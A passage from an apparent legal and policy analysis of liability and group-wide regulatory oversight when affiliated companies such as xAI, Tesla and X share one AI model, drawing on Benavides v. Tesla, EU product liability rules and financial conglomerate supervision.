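*Benavides v. Tesla* concerns Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, not Grok, but it is the best guide to how a jury might divide fault between a careless person and an automated system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a dropped phone (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

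In August 2025 the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million and assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*.

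Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let Autopilot operate on roads it wasn't designed for and had oversold it. Advertising also mattered before the trial. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the judge's opinion mentioned a 2016 Tesla video whose caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". The footage later turned out to be staged.

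Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, where the case appears to be still pending. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) summarises a brief from business groups, which object that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct wasn't reprehensible enough to punish and that the jury mainly blamed the driver. The argument about the driver's blame is weak against the compensatory award, which already excludes the driver's two-thirds, but stronger against the punitive award, which is almost five times as large.

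Florida's attorney general has also filed arguments in the appeal. They overlap with a bill that failed in a state senate committee in March and would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, Electrek reported. If the court overturns the verdict, it may do so on narrow grounds, such as the size of the punitive award, and leave the division of fault unchanged.

These shares can determine how much the pump patient collects. Suppose a jury finds the pump maker 40 per cent at fault and the developer 60 per cent, and the developer has no money. In a state with Florida's rule, she collects $2 million of her $5 million. In a state that lets her recover everything from any liable defendant, she collects all $5 million from the pump maker, which is left with a worthless claim against the developer, its sister company.

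### When a parent or controlling owner has to pay

The patient might turn to the parent company, but shareholders normally lose only what they invested, and this limited liability applies even to a parent that owns all of a subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court explained when a parent has to pay anyway. The case concerned the cost of cleaning up pollution at a chemical plant in Michigan that had belonged to a subsidiary. The Court described two routes:

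- A court can disregard the separate companies, known as "piercing the corporate veil", if the owner has abused them, for instance by mixing their money or using a company to commit fraud.
- The parent is liable for its own conduct if it ran the plant itself. Owning the subsidiary, appointing its directors and watching its budget don't count as running it.

Many people hold jobs at both a parent company and its subsidiary. The Court said judges should presume that such a person acts for the subsidiary when making decisions about its business. It thought the actions of a parent's employee with no job at the subsidiary were better evidence of the parent's own involvement, and one such employee had handled pollution matters at the Michigan plant.

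*Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution statute, but courts use the same distinction in other cases. If a SpaceX manager with no post at xAI ordered the release of an update over xAI engineers' objections, an injured person could argue that SpaceX was directly at fault. Musk's decisions are harder to use against SpaceX because of the presumption. When he decides to put Grok in cars, a court would probably start by presuming that he acted as Tesla's chief executive, which would mean SpaceX was not responsible.

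Claimants would find it harder still to collect from Tesla for xAI's mistakes, or from xAI for Tesla's. Tesla and SpaceX are Texas corporations, and in *SSP Partners v. Gladstrong Investments* (2008), the Texas Supreme Court refused to make affiliates pay each other's debts merely because they share names, offices, staff and accounts. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) combines the past results of SpaceX, xAI and X on the ground that the companies were already "under common control" before they merged. A claimant could cite that as evidence of who was in charge, but common control alone doesn't make one company liable for another's debts.

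Like any other shareholder, Musk is protected from his companies' debts. That protection doesn't cover wrongs he commits himself. New Mexico is suing him personally over Grok's images, partly on the theory that he ignored warnings.

Limited liability matters most if the developer can't pay. WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reported in May 2026 that SpaceX's AI unit, which includes X, had an operating loss of more than $6.3 billion in 2025. A person who wins a large judgment against xAI alone may therefore depend on SpaceX's willingness to keep funding it. SpaceX has strong commercial reasons to do so while Grok is central to its plans, but the injured person can't enforce them.

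### The same fault in four American lawsuits

A medical device maker's exposure to lawsuits depends on how the FDA let the device onto the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempts (overrides) state-law claims that a device with premarket approval is unsafe, unless the claim rests on a breach of the FDA's own requirements. Infusion pumps generally need only clearance, and under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) most claims about cleared devices can go ahead, so a patient harmed by a pump could sue its maker.

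A brain implant that won premarket approval would have much more protection, although it can do more damage. But if the developer changed the weights in an approved implant without the required FDA approval, the patient could argue that the protection no longer applied because the company was not selling the device the FDA had approved.

The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 also protects most suppliers of implant parts from liability. However, a court can treat a supplier as the manufacturer if the two share an owner and the manufacturer can't pay. US law rarely makes a supplier liable because an affiliate can't pay. No court seems to have decided whether a model on a server counts as a part of an implant.

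Federal vehicle law expressly preserves most lawsuits. The Supreme Court barred one kind in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) because it conflicted with a federal standard that deliberately gave carmakers a choice about airbags. No federal standard covers the accuracy of a car's voice assistant, so a claim about bad towing advice would not create such a conflict.

A driver who ruins the motor by following the advice would have to rely on the warranty, because most states don't allow a product liability claim for damage a product does only to itself. A pedestrian hit by the towed car could sue for injuries.

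The carmaker might argue that the advice is information, not a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that product liability didn't cover the ideas in the book. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that faulty software might also be a product. An assistant built into a car to explain that car looks much more like a chart than an encyclopedia.

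If a faulty task card leads to an aircraft crash, passengers would normally claim from the airline. On international flights, the Montreal Convention makes the airline pay proven losses up to a little over $200,000 per passenger, whether or not it was at fault. Above that, the airline is liable unless it proves that it wasn't negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. It could try to recover the money from the maintenance company. Passengers could also sue the maintenance company directly for negligence, and the missing "not" would help their case because mechanics are supposed to follow the manufacturer's manual.

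FAA approval doesn't give aircraft makers the protection that *Riegel* gives device makers. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court held that product liability claims about an approved aircraft engine could generally proceed. The developer also couldn't rely on FAA approval because the FAA never approved the task-card model. Although the developer would be only distantly connected to the passengers, plaintiffs might want to sue it if the maintenance company had little insurance.

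**The platform.** Suppose the model removes a post reporting a threat, and the person under threat is attacked. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an online service may not be treated as the publisher of information provided by someone else. Courts have applied this to removing posts as well as leaving them up, so the victim would almost certainly lose a suit against the platform. Even without Section 230, she would need to show that the platform owed her a duty to keep the post online.

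It is disputed whether Section 230 also covers text or images that a platform's own AI produces. The statute denies protection to anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content, and when Grok writes a post, it is hard to argue that its developer had no part in creating it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 hearing that AI output might fall outside the protection, and Section 230's two main authors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said they never meant it to cover such output. Defenders of immunity reply that a model responds to users' requests and draws on other people's words, much as a search engine does when it writes a snippet. They also fear that developers facing constant lawsuits would block much lawful speech. The case against immunity fits the statute's wording better, particularly when a model produces a new image.

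Because xAI is a separate company, X could argue that Grok's posts come from "another" provider and claim immunity for its sister company's output. Plaintiffs would reply that X built Grok into its service and shares responsibility for what it posts. The states suing over Grok's images avoid some of this dispute by relying on what the companies said about their safeguards.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

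The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said after 9 December, but a correction in May changed the date.) It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it settles an old dispute by listing software as a product. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that this includes software that runs in the cloud.

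A patient in a European country that has adopted the new rules could claim from the pump maker and from the developer, as the maker of a defective component. Each can be liable for the full amount. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, as xAI is, its importer or authorised representative is liable too. A contract can't limit this liability to the patient. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the pump's design, or the pump maker's instructions to the developer, caused the defect, so it would have a strong reason to blame its sister company's system prompt.

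Under the directive, a manufacturer is also fully liable to a victim outside the car even if a third party, such as the driver, contributed to the harm. On the jury's findings in *Benavides*, Tesla would have owed the victims all $129 million in compensation, instead of 33 per cent, and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee, the driver. The total would still have been little more than half of the Florida verdict, because the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

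**Control after sale.** Under the directive, a manufacturer can generally avoid liability if the defect probably arose after it released the product. This defence fails if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The faulty overnight update would clearly count as within the pump maker's control, since the pump maker let the developer supply it. A company can also avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. That would be difficult to prove for a dropped "not", because a longer test would have found it.

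A car sold in 2025 stays under the old rules, but according to the directive's preamble, a software update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release. The companies and their customers could easily disagree about whether new weights are a substantial modification.

**Evidence.** A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A patient can't easily prove anything about a trillion weights, so the directive helps in several ways:

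- Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. If the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use, or if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

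The defendant can try to rebut each of these presumptions. A photograph of the pump's screen beside the nurse's original text might establish an obvious malfunction.

The disclosure rule covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which is a problem for the patient when a separate company holds the evidence. If she sues only the pump maker, it may answer that the developer has the test records, so she would do better to sue both. A contract that gave the pump maker audit rights would strengthen her argument that it could get the records. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the pump maker not to ask for those rights, which would be bad for safety.

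The four products fare differently under the directive.

| Product | Who may be liable | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Infusion pump | Pump maker and developer | National law decides whether the patient can recover for pain and suffering |
| Car assistant | Carmaker and developer | No compensation for damage to the car itself |
| Task cards | Developer; perhaps the maintenance company, if it built the tool for its own use | Passengers can claim for injuries, but an airline can't claim for its aircraft |
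| Moderation | Platform and developer | A victim would have to link the removal to a physical injury, psychological illness, damaged property or lost private data |

**National laws.** A directive binds governments, which must turn it into national law. At least four countries had adopted the rules shortly before the deadline, but not all had. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had drafts then, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria had only a ministry's draft by 4 December, according to Januschewsky, who expects little difference in the end because governments have little freedom over the content.

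A patient in a country that is late putting the directive into national law can't normally enforce it directly against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. For a time, a claim over the same pump fault could be easy in Budapest and difficult in Athens.

The national versions also differ somewhat. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland's draft leaves out the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany and eight other countries keep it. Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order a company to create new documents by compiling existing information, which could greatly help someone faced with millions of log entries. Britain is outside the directive and still uses its 1987 law.

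The directive doesn't cover some harms an AI model can cause, such as discrimination or a damaged reputation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026, while centre-right members argued that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act imposes duties and fines, but the fines don't go to the injured person.

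### Indemnities and insurance

Companies usually decide in advance which of them will bear a loss. One way to do this is an indemnity, a promise to cover another company's losses. If the developer in the example indemnifies the pump maker, it reimburses the pump maker for the $5 million owed to the patient. The parent owns both companies, so its accounts show a $5 million loss either way.

Tesla and xAI have different shareholders, so an indemnity from xAI would be worth more to Tesla than one from a company with the same shareholders. But Musk would lose personally if xAI paid, because he owns a larger share of SpaceX, xAI's parent, than of Tesla. Nothing public shows whether xAI has promised to indemnify Tesla for harm caused by Grok.

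The developer's indemnities can also fall short when several sister companies claim at once. Suppose the developer has $100 million available and has indemnified all four companies. Each expects claims of no more than $40 million, so each considers itself safe. But all four products depend on the same model, and the faulty update produces the maximum claims in all of them at the same time. The developer owes $160 million and can pay only 62.5 cents on the dollar.

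Unlike an indemnity between group companies, insurance brings in money from outside the group. But a group often buys one insurance programme for all its companies, which then share its limit. Some policies also treat every claim from a single defect as one event. The group then pays only one deductible, but a $50 million limit per event would have to cover claims over the pumps, cars and aircraft combined. Many policies exclude lawsuits between companies on the same policy, so the insurer may not pay if the carmaker sues the developer. A "captive" insurer, which the group owns, moves the loss around inside the group, much as an indemnity does, unless it buys cover from outside.

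Insurers have also begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. Insurers worry particularly about one model causing thousands of claims at once, a risk that affiliated companies take when they share a model. Some specialists sell separate AI cover, but a small pump maker might discover only after an injury that its existing policy excludes AI. Reed Smith advises companies to compare their policies with the new directive and with any indemnities they have promised.

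These arrangements don't change what the injured person can claim. They can, however, determine whether the defendant is able to pay.

### What SpaceX has set aside

SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025, according to WIRED. By its first quarterly report as a listed company, on 4 August 2026, the figure was $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026).

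WIRED wrote only that some of the losses could come from complaints about Grok's sexualised images, so the reserve shouldn't be called a fund for Grok's victims. The legal disputes in the August report also included content moderation, privacy and patents, according to *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026). SpaceX hasn't published how much of the reserve is for each type of dispute. The fall from $530 million might reflect payments, settlements or lower estimates, so it doesn't by itself mean that the legal risk fell.

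Under US accounting rules, a company records such a reserve only for losses that are probable and that it can reasonably estimate, so a huge but uncertain claim may add nothing to it. The August figure also predates the lawsuits that Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico filed in November and December. SpaceX may pay less than the reserve or far more.

SpaceX made a profit of $4.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SpaceX profit soars as Elon Musk weighs potential merger with Tesla* (Williams, 2026). The whole August reserve is only about 8 per cent of that.

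### Brazil freezes Starlink's accounts

In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, made one of Elon Musk's companies pay another's fines. He had ordered X to block accounts that he linked to disinformation and attacks on democracy. X refused, ran up fines and closed its Brazilian office in August, which left the court little to collect from. Moraes then froze the Brazilian bank accounts of SpaceX's Starlink, reasoning that Musk's companies formed a single economic group. He also ordered internet providers to block X across the country.

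In September the court took about 18.35 million reais ($3.3 million) from the two companies, roughly 11 million of it from Starlink, and unfroze their accounts. X eventually complied with the orders, and Moraes let it return in October.

SpaceX did not own X at the time. The companies shared a controlling owner, but many of SpaceX's investors had no stake in X and no say in what it did. Starlink had not published the posts and didn't get a hearing before the freeze. Under Brazil's Civil Code, belonging to the same economic group is not enough to disregard a company's separate existence unless there is some abuse, such as mixing assets. Starlink also had customers in remote areas with few other ways to get online.

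In favour of the freeze, Musk controlled both companies, and X had closed its office while its fines were growing. If courts always respected the separation between companies, a controlling owner could keep valuable assets in one and ignore orders addressed to another. The freeze also produced the money within about two weeks. Whether it changed X's behaviour is less clear, because X lost millions of Brazilian users to the ban at the same time.

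The argument about abuse would justify taking action against whoever closed the office, but it doesn't really explain why Starlink's other investors should pay. EU competition law is more careful. In *Sumal* (2021), the EU's highest court allowed victims of a truck cartel to sue a subsidiary for its parent's conduct, but only if the subsidiary's business was connected with the subject of the infringement. Starlink's sale of internet access had little to do with X's refusal to block accounts. A pump maker that used a faulty model would have a much closer connection with the developer that supplied it.

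SpaceX now owns both X and Starlink, so today its shareholders would be paying for a company they own. Tesla's shareholders could still object, as SpaceX's could in 2024. Any group with safety-critical products also faces a practical danger. If a court froze the illustrative pump maker's accounts over fines imposed on the platform, it might be unable to pay the staff who answer its emergency line.

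### Whether liability makes companies more careful

In theory, a company that must pay for the harm it causes will spend money to prevent it, but this depends on victims winning compensation. If a fault causes harm worth *h* a year and victims recover a fraction *q* of it, the company expects to pay *qh* a year. A company that considers only money will spend up to that amount each year on prevention.

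Suppose the dropped "not" causes $20 million of harm a year across the group, and checkers that would prevent it cost $3 million. If victims recover everything, the group saves money by paying for the checkers. If only a tenth of the harm leads to successful claims, the group expects to pay $2 million and saves money by leaving the fault in place.

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell proposed in 1998 that courts should correct for this by using punitive damages to raise the total to *h*/*q*. In *Benavides* the total was 5.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would fit the formula if about one in six victims of comparable crashes won compensation. Nobody knows the real rate, and juries don't use the formula, but a large punitive award can be reasonable when most victims never sue.

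The fraction *q* probably varies a lot across the four products. When a pump harms someone, there are logs, a known patient and a nurse who remembers what she wrote. Accident investigators examine a crashed airliner closely, so they would probably find the task card. A stranded driver may never learn that the assistant misread the manual, and someone harmed because the platform removed a post has almost no claim in the United States. Liability therefore gives the group good reasons to fix the pump and the task cards, but much weaker reasons to fix the other two. If the pump maker only adds a checker to its own screen, it removes the claims most likely to succeed and leaves the fault in the cars.

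Because SpaceX owns both X and xAI, it pays whichever one a jury blames. It therefore gains little from a dispute between them and has good reason to fix the fault wherever that is cheapest. Tesla and xAI, by contrast, can each benefit from blaming the other. That might help the victim in a lawsuit over Grok in a car, because each company would have a reason to produce evidence against the other, unless their shared chief executive preferred that neither did.

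Evidence may matter more than any legal doctrine. In *Benavides*, Tesla said it didn't have important data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. A model on a server leaves nothing in the car to recover. Unless someone has kept the prompt, the answer and the version number, the victim may be unable to show which company's part of the system failed, or even that the "not" was missing. Courts can order companies to hand over logs, but only if the companies kept them.

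## Ways to supervise the group as a whole

Group-wide supervision means overseeing a corporate group as a whole as well as each company in it. Financial regulators have practised it for more than twenty years. In the illustrative group, it would give someone the job of comparing what happens in all four companies before an injury occurs. No authority has that job now, although a court can order any of the companies to hand over its logs after an injury.

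### Banks and insurers in one group

In the 1990s large financial groups increasingly combined banks, insurers and securities firms, but each company's supervisor saw only its own part. Two companies in a group could count the same capital as protection against their losses, and trouble in one could spread to the others. In 1996 the international bodies of banking, securities and insurance supervisors set up a committee, the Joint Forum, to address these problems. Under its principles, supervisors should share information, one of them should take responsibility for the group as a whole, and they should have some access to group companies that nobody regulates. The principles have no legal force unless lawmakers adopt them. The EU passed legislation based on them in 2002, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2010).

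The European Union's *Directive 2002/87/EC* (2002), known as the Financial Conglomerates Directive, applies to groups with significant business both in insurance and in banking or investment services.

- One of the existing supervisors becomes the coordinator, which gathers information and plans joint work. The others keep all their powers.
- At least once a year, the group reports significant transactions between its companies and any concentration of risk large enough to threaten them.
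- Supervisors must send one another essential information without waiting for a request, and must normally consult before imposing a major sanction that affects another supervisor's work.
- They can obtain relevant information from any company in the group, regulated or not.

Two details of the directive would suit a shared AI model well. Its definition of a transaction covers any way in which a regulated company relies on another group company to fulfil an obligation, "whether or not for payment". A free model could therefore count, whereas SpaceX's related-party policy applies only to deals above $120,000. The coordinator also decides which types of transaction and risk each group has to report, although the default reporting threshold is still an amount of money.

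Supervisors can also agree to treat companies without a common parent as a conglomerate if someone holds stakes in them or has significant influence over them. A stake normally means 20 per cent or more, and Musk owns about that much of Tesla. An AI law with similar wording could cover Tesla and SpaceX together without proof that Musk controls Tesla.

It is hard to say how well the directive works, because nobody can count the failures it prevented. The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of Financial Conglomerates 2025* (2026) names 58 groups. The European Central Bank coordinates supervision of 26 of them, and seven have a full or partial waiver. A review summarised by Parltrack, which tracks EU legislation, found that the directive was applied unevenly across sectors and borders. The review recommended making it clearer which parent company is responsible and strengthening enforcement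 against that company. Supervisors had already gained new powers over parent companies in 2011, after the financial crisis exposed loopholes, according to the European Commission.

The American insurer AIG is the worst precedent for group supervision. A minor federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, supervised the whole group because AIG owned a small savings bank. French authorities accepted the agency's supervision as equivalent to what the directive required. An AIG subsidiary sold contracts that insured investors against losses on tens of billions of dollars of mortgage-related securities. The agency had the legal power to examine that subsidiary but missed the danger. The contracts nearly bankrupted AIG in 2008, and the US government committed about $182 billion to its rescue.

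Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, had the opposite problem. The German regulator supervised Wirecard's bank but treated the parent as a technology company. Insurance Journal reported that EU supervisors later cited the case as a warning about groups that combine financial and other businesses.

The directive does not cover most such groups. Unless a regulated financial company heads the group, the directive applies only if financial business makes up more than 40 per cent of the group's balance sheet. Commission officials had considered wider groups. One passage reproduced by EU Monitor gives the example of Australia's Macquarie group, which had both a bank and an airport, and says that poor safety at the airport could affect customers' trust in the bank. But the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2012)785* (2012) reached no conclusion on how to extend the rules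 to such groups.

Ten years later the supervisory authorities suggested group-wide supervision for technology companies that offer financial services, according to Freshfields' *ESAs publish response to European Commission call for advice on digital finance*. In 2024 they warned that overseeing these companies one activity at a time could leave risks from dependencies within the group poorly controlled, as Advisor.ca's *BigTechs’ foray into financials draws scrutiny* reported. In 2025 they were still mapping which groups offered which financial services. A similar law for AI would probably take years too.

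For a shared model, the parts worth copying are the yearly map of who depends on whom and the duty to pass on essential information without being asked. The capital rules are not useful for this purpose.

### Limits on dealings between a bank and its affiliates

US banking law restricts a bank's dealings with its affiliates. Section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act, which dates from 1933, caps a bank's loans to any one affiliate, purchases of that affiliate's assets and similar deals at 10 per cent of the bank's capital, and at 20 per cent for all affiliates together. Loans generally need collateral worth at least as much as the loan, and the bank normally can't buy an affiliate's bad assets. Section 23B, which Congress added in 1987, requires terms at least as favourable to the bank as those of a comparable deal with an unaffiliated company.

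These rules are clear and easy to check, but the Federal Reserve relaxed them when they would have hurt most. In August 2007 it allowed Citigroup's and Bank of America's banks each to lend up to $25 billion to their securities affiliates. Law professor Saule Omarova argued in 2011 that exemptions like these had hollowed out Section 23A. The loans may well have helped calm the markets, so regulators will always be tempted to grant such exemptions in a crisis. Since 2010 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which has to pay if an insured bank fails, has been able to object to new exemptions.

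A percentage cap doesn't transfer well, since nobody can measure a pump's dependence on a model as a percentage. The rough equivalent of collateral is the fallback that lets the pump run without the model. Section 23B transfers almost directly. A regulator could require the developer to give its sister companies safety terms at least as good as an outside customer of the same size would get, including test records, notice of updates and the right to stay on an old version. Outside customers may get poor terms themselves, so the regulator would also need to set a minimum. Any exemption should require the consent of a second authority, ideally the one responsible for the people who could get hurt.

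### Suppliers that many banks depend on

Banks with different owners can depend on the same cloud company. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the EU's financial supervisory authorities designate such a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They designated 19 suppliers in November 2025 and made the European Banking Authority the lead overseer of each, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing frontier models.

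The lead overseer works with joint examination teams, and the suppliers pay for the oversight. The overseer can demand documents and inspect premises, and a supplier that refuses faces daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover. But the overseer can only recommend changes. If the supplier declines to make them, the banks' own regulators can, as a last resort, make the banks stop using the service.

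Britain's regime, whose rules also took effect in January 2025, gives regulators stronger formal powers. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority can give a designated supplier direct orders and forbid it to serve financial firms. But neither the British nor the EU regime has much of a record yet. The Treasury must designate a supplier before the regulators can use these powers, and a parliamentary committee complained in January 2026 that the Treasury had not designated any. The EU's overseers were still drafting their plans for 2026 at the end of 2025.

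An AI law could usefully borrow DORA's idea that an authority can oversee a supplier because many regulated companies depend on it, regardless of who owns it. But it should not copy the exemption in DORA's designation rules for technology suppliers that mainly serve companies in their own financial group. That exemption is reasonable in finance, where supervisors already look at the group as a whole. In an AI law, it would exempt a developer that mainly served its sister companies.

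### Existing cooperation on AI

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum began in 2020 as a voluntary arrangement among digital regulators. In 2024 it opened a one-year pilot in which a company with a question for several members could get a single informal answer. The service was useful, but the illustrative pump maker couldn't have used it to consult its own regulator, because the device regulator isn't a member. The forum has no power to investigate or give orders.

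The EU AI Board has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the AI Act consistently, but it cannot order a company to do anything. It has some contact with sector regulators. For example, the European Supervisory Authorities reported that financial supervisors gave expert advice to the board's subgroup on sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products.

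No existing body had the job of group-wide supervision, so New York City Council improvised by calling a hearing. In mid-September 2026 its speaker, Julie Menin, asked the heads of five AI companies to take part. Meta agreed, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic followed once she had authorised subpoenas. xAI, which the Council calls SpaceXAI, didn't answer, so she subpoenaed it on 28 September (Stan, *'These firms owe it to the public'*, 2026). *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI* (Tissera, 2026) reports that this was the first time she had used her subpoena power. The company missed the hearing on 5 October and agreed to testify only when it faced enforcement in court, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX Finally Agrees To Testify* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

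At the second hearing, on 16 October, Menin said she had made a sexualised image of herself with Grok within seconds. Devin Kim, the engineer who is suing xAI, told the Council that only three of its 200 technical employees had worked on safety training in his time there. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who handles government affairs for the company, testified under oath that she was unaware of his dismissal or his allegations, and she said the safety team could look into the image (BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*). Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the Council's technology committee, complained that AI companies could not answer basic questions about privacy and guardrails (The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’*, 2026).

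The Council got a company representative under oath within three weeks of its subpoena, which is fast. But the company could choose a witness who didn't know the answers, and the Council had no engineers to send in afterwards. Its committee plans letters, bills and advocacy. One bill would bar companies from selling or deploying an AI system in the city without outside validation and a way for a person to shut it down. Until the Council passes such a bill, it can embarrass xAI but can't order it to change Grok. Press accounts of the hearing mention no questions about Grok in Teslas.

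### Six options for a shared model

The table applies each option to the illustrative group and its dropped "not".

| Option | Oversight gap it would close | Legal power it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead regulator | Nobody has the job of looking at all four products | A law that names the lead and lets it question every company in the group | Permanent staff who understand four industries |
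| College of regulators | The aviation and device authorities don't know they have the same fault | Permission to exchange confidential records | Slow decisions among many members |
| Common model file | No authority knows which products run on version 7 | A duty on the developer to keep the file and open it to the authorities | Revision at every update, and the risk of leaks |
| Shared incident channel | Each report looks like an isolated mistake | A duty to name the model version in reports, and permission to pool them | Sorting out false alarms |
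| Direct oversight of the developer | Each regulator can fix one product, but the fault stays in the weights | Power to order a correction, a rollback or a withdrawal | Scarce experts, and wide damage from a mistaken order |
| Review across uses | A failure in one product prompts no check of the others | A duty to find out, by a deadline, whether other products are affected | Many reviews that find nothing |

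#### A lead regulator

Under the Financial Conglomerates Directive, the lead supervisor is often the authority for the largest company in the most important sector. In the illustrative group, that might well be the media regulator, although the platform's mistakes are the easiest to reverse. Choosing the lead by the worst possible harm would point to the aviation or device authority, but neither knows much about moderating posts.

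AIG's supervisor had this problem, and it also depended on fees from the companies it supervised. A group that answers mainly to one agency has only that agency to win over, and the agency's staff may hope to work for the group one day. With four separate regulators, a stubborn inspector at any of them can still challenge the group, which is a useful check. A lead regulator for AI should therefore be little more than the chair of a supervisory college, able to ask questions and call meetings but not to overrule the device authority on a pump.

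#### A college of regulators

A college is a standing body of all the authorities that supervise one company or group. Quite large colleges have proved workable in finance. In the college for the Belgian group KBC, the European Central Bank coordinates with seven other authorities from six countries. A college for the illustrative group would need about a dozen authorities if the group sold all its products in the United States, the EU and Britain.

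If 12 authorities each sent two people to a two-day meeting every quarter, the college would use 192 working days a year, less than one full-time job. But three months is far too long to wait when a fault is active. If the group issued five reversed instructions a day, it would issue about 450 between meetings. The members would therefore need named contacts and permission to call one another the same day.

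Confidentiality is the harder problem, particularly in the United States, where different laws limit what the FDA and NHTSA can share. The directive allows regulators to exchange information but requires the recipient to keep it as confidential as the sender had to. Congress could write a similar rule for a college. Companies could still fairly object if a regulator fined the platform using a document they had supplied for a pump review. The law could let the college use shared documents to find and fix hazards, but require a separate request before anyone used them to impose a penalty.

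#### A common model file

The developer would keep one file for each version of the model, with test results, known faults, assumptions of use, the history of changes and a list of the regulated products that run on that version. Each product maker would add a short annex on its own use. The FDA's master files already work a little like this, but only for the FDA.

A common file could reduce duplicated work. Suppose four authorities each ask for much the same evidence in a different format, and each answer takes 200 hours. The group then spends 800 hours on each version of the model. One common file at 200 hours, plus four annexes at 20 hours each, would take 280. The saving disappears if the authorities also keep asking for their own formats, as agencies tend to do unless a law stops them.

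A list of a model's known faults would also help attackers, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. The file should never contain the weights, and a vehicle inspector doesn't need the details of a weapons test. If all four authorities rely on the same false statement in the file, it becomes a source of common-cause failure, so at least one authority should rerun a sample of the developer's tests for each major version.

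#### A shared incident channel

Suppose people notice and report one reversed instruction in 20. The pumps display about one reversed instruction a day, so the device authority waits 40 days on average for its second report, before which nobody could suspect a pattern. The aviation authority waits 800 days. If reports about all four products go to one channel, the second arrives after eight days on average.

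The calculation assumes that an analyst can tell that the two reports stem from the same fault. Each report would therefore need the model version and a common label for the fault, so that "misprinted card" and "wrong pump message" end up in the same list. Reports of near misses would also have to count, because a dropped word usually has no effect. The channel would also collect many complaints unrelated to the model.

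EU financial authorities have built something similar for cyberattacks and technical failures that could threaten the financial system. The European Supervisory Authorities report that in 2025 they agreed on a protocol for coordinating in a crisis, then tested whether members could be reached in the second quarter and how they reacted in the fourth. An AI channel should have similar drills, because an untested contact list is likely to include people who have changed jobs.

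Of the six options, this one probably gives the most safety for the least money. It changes no regulator's powers and adds only a few fields to forms that most of the companies already fill in.

#### Direct oversight of the developer

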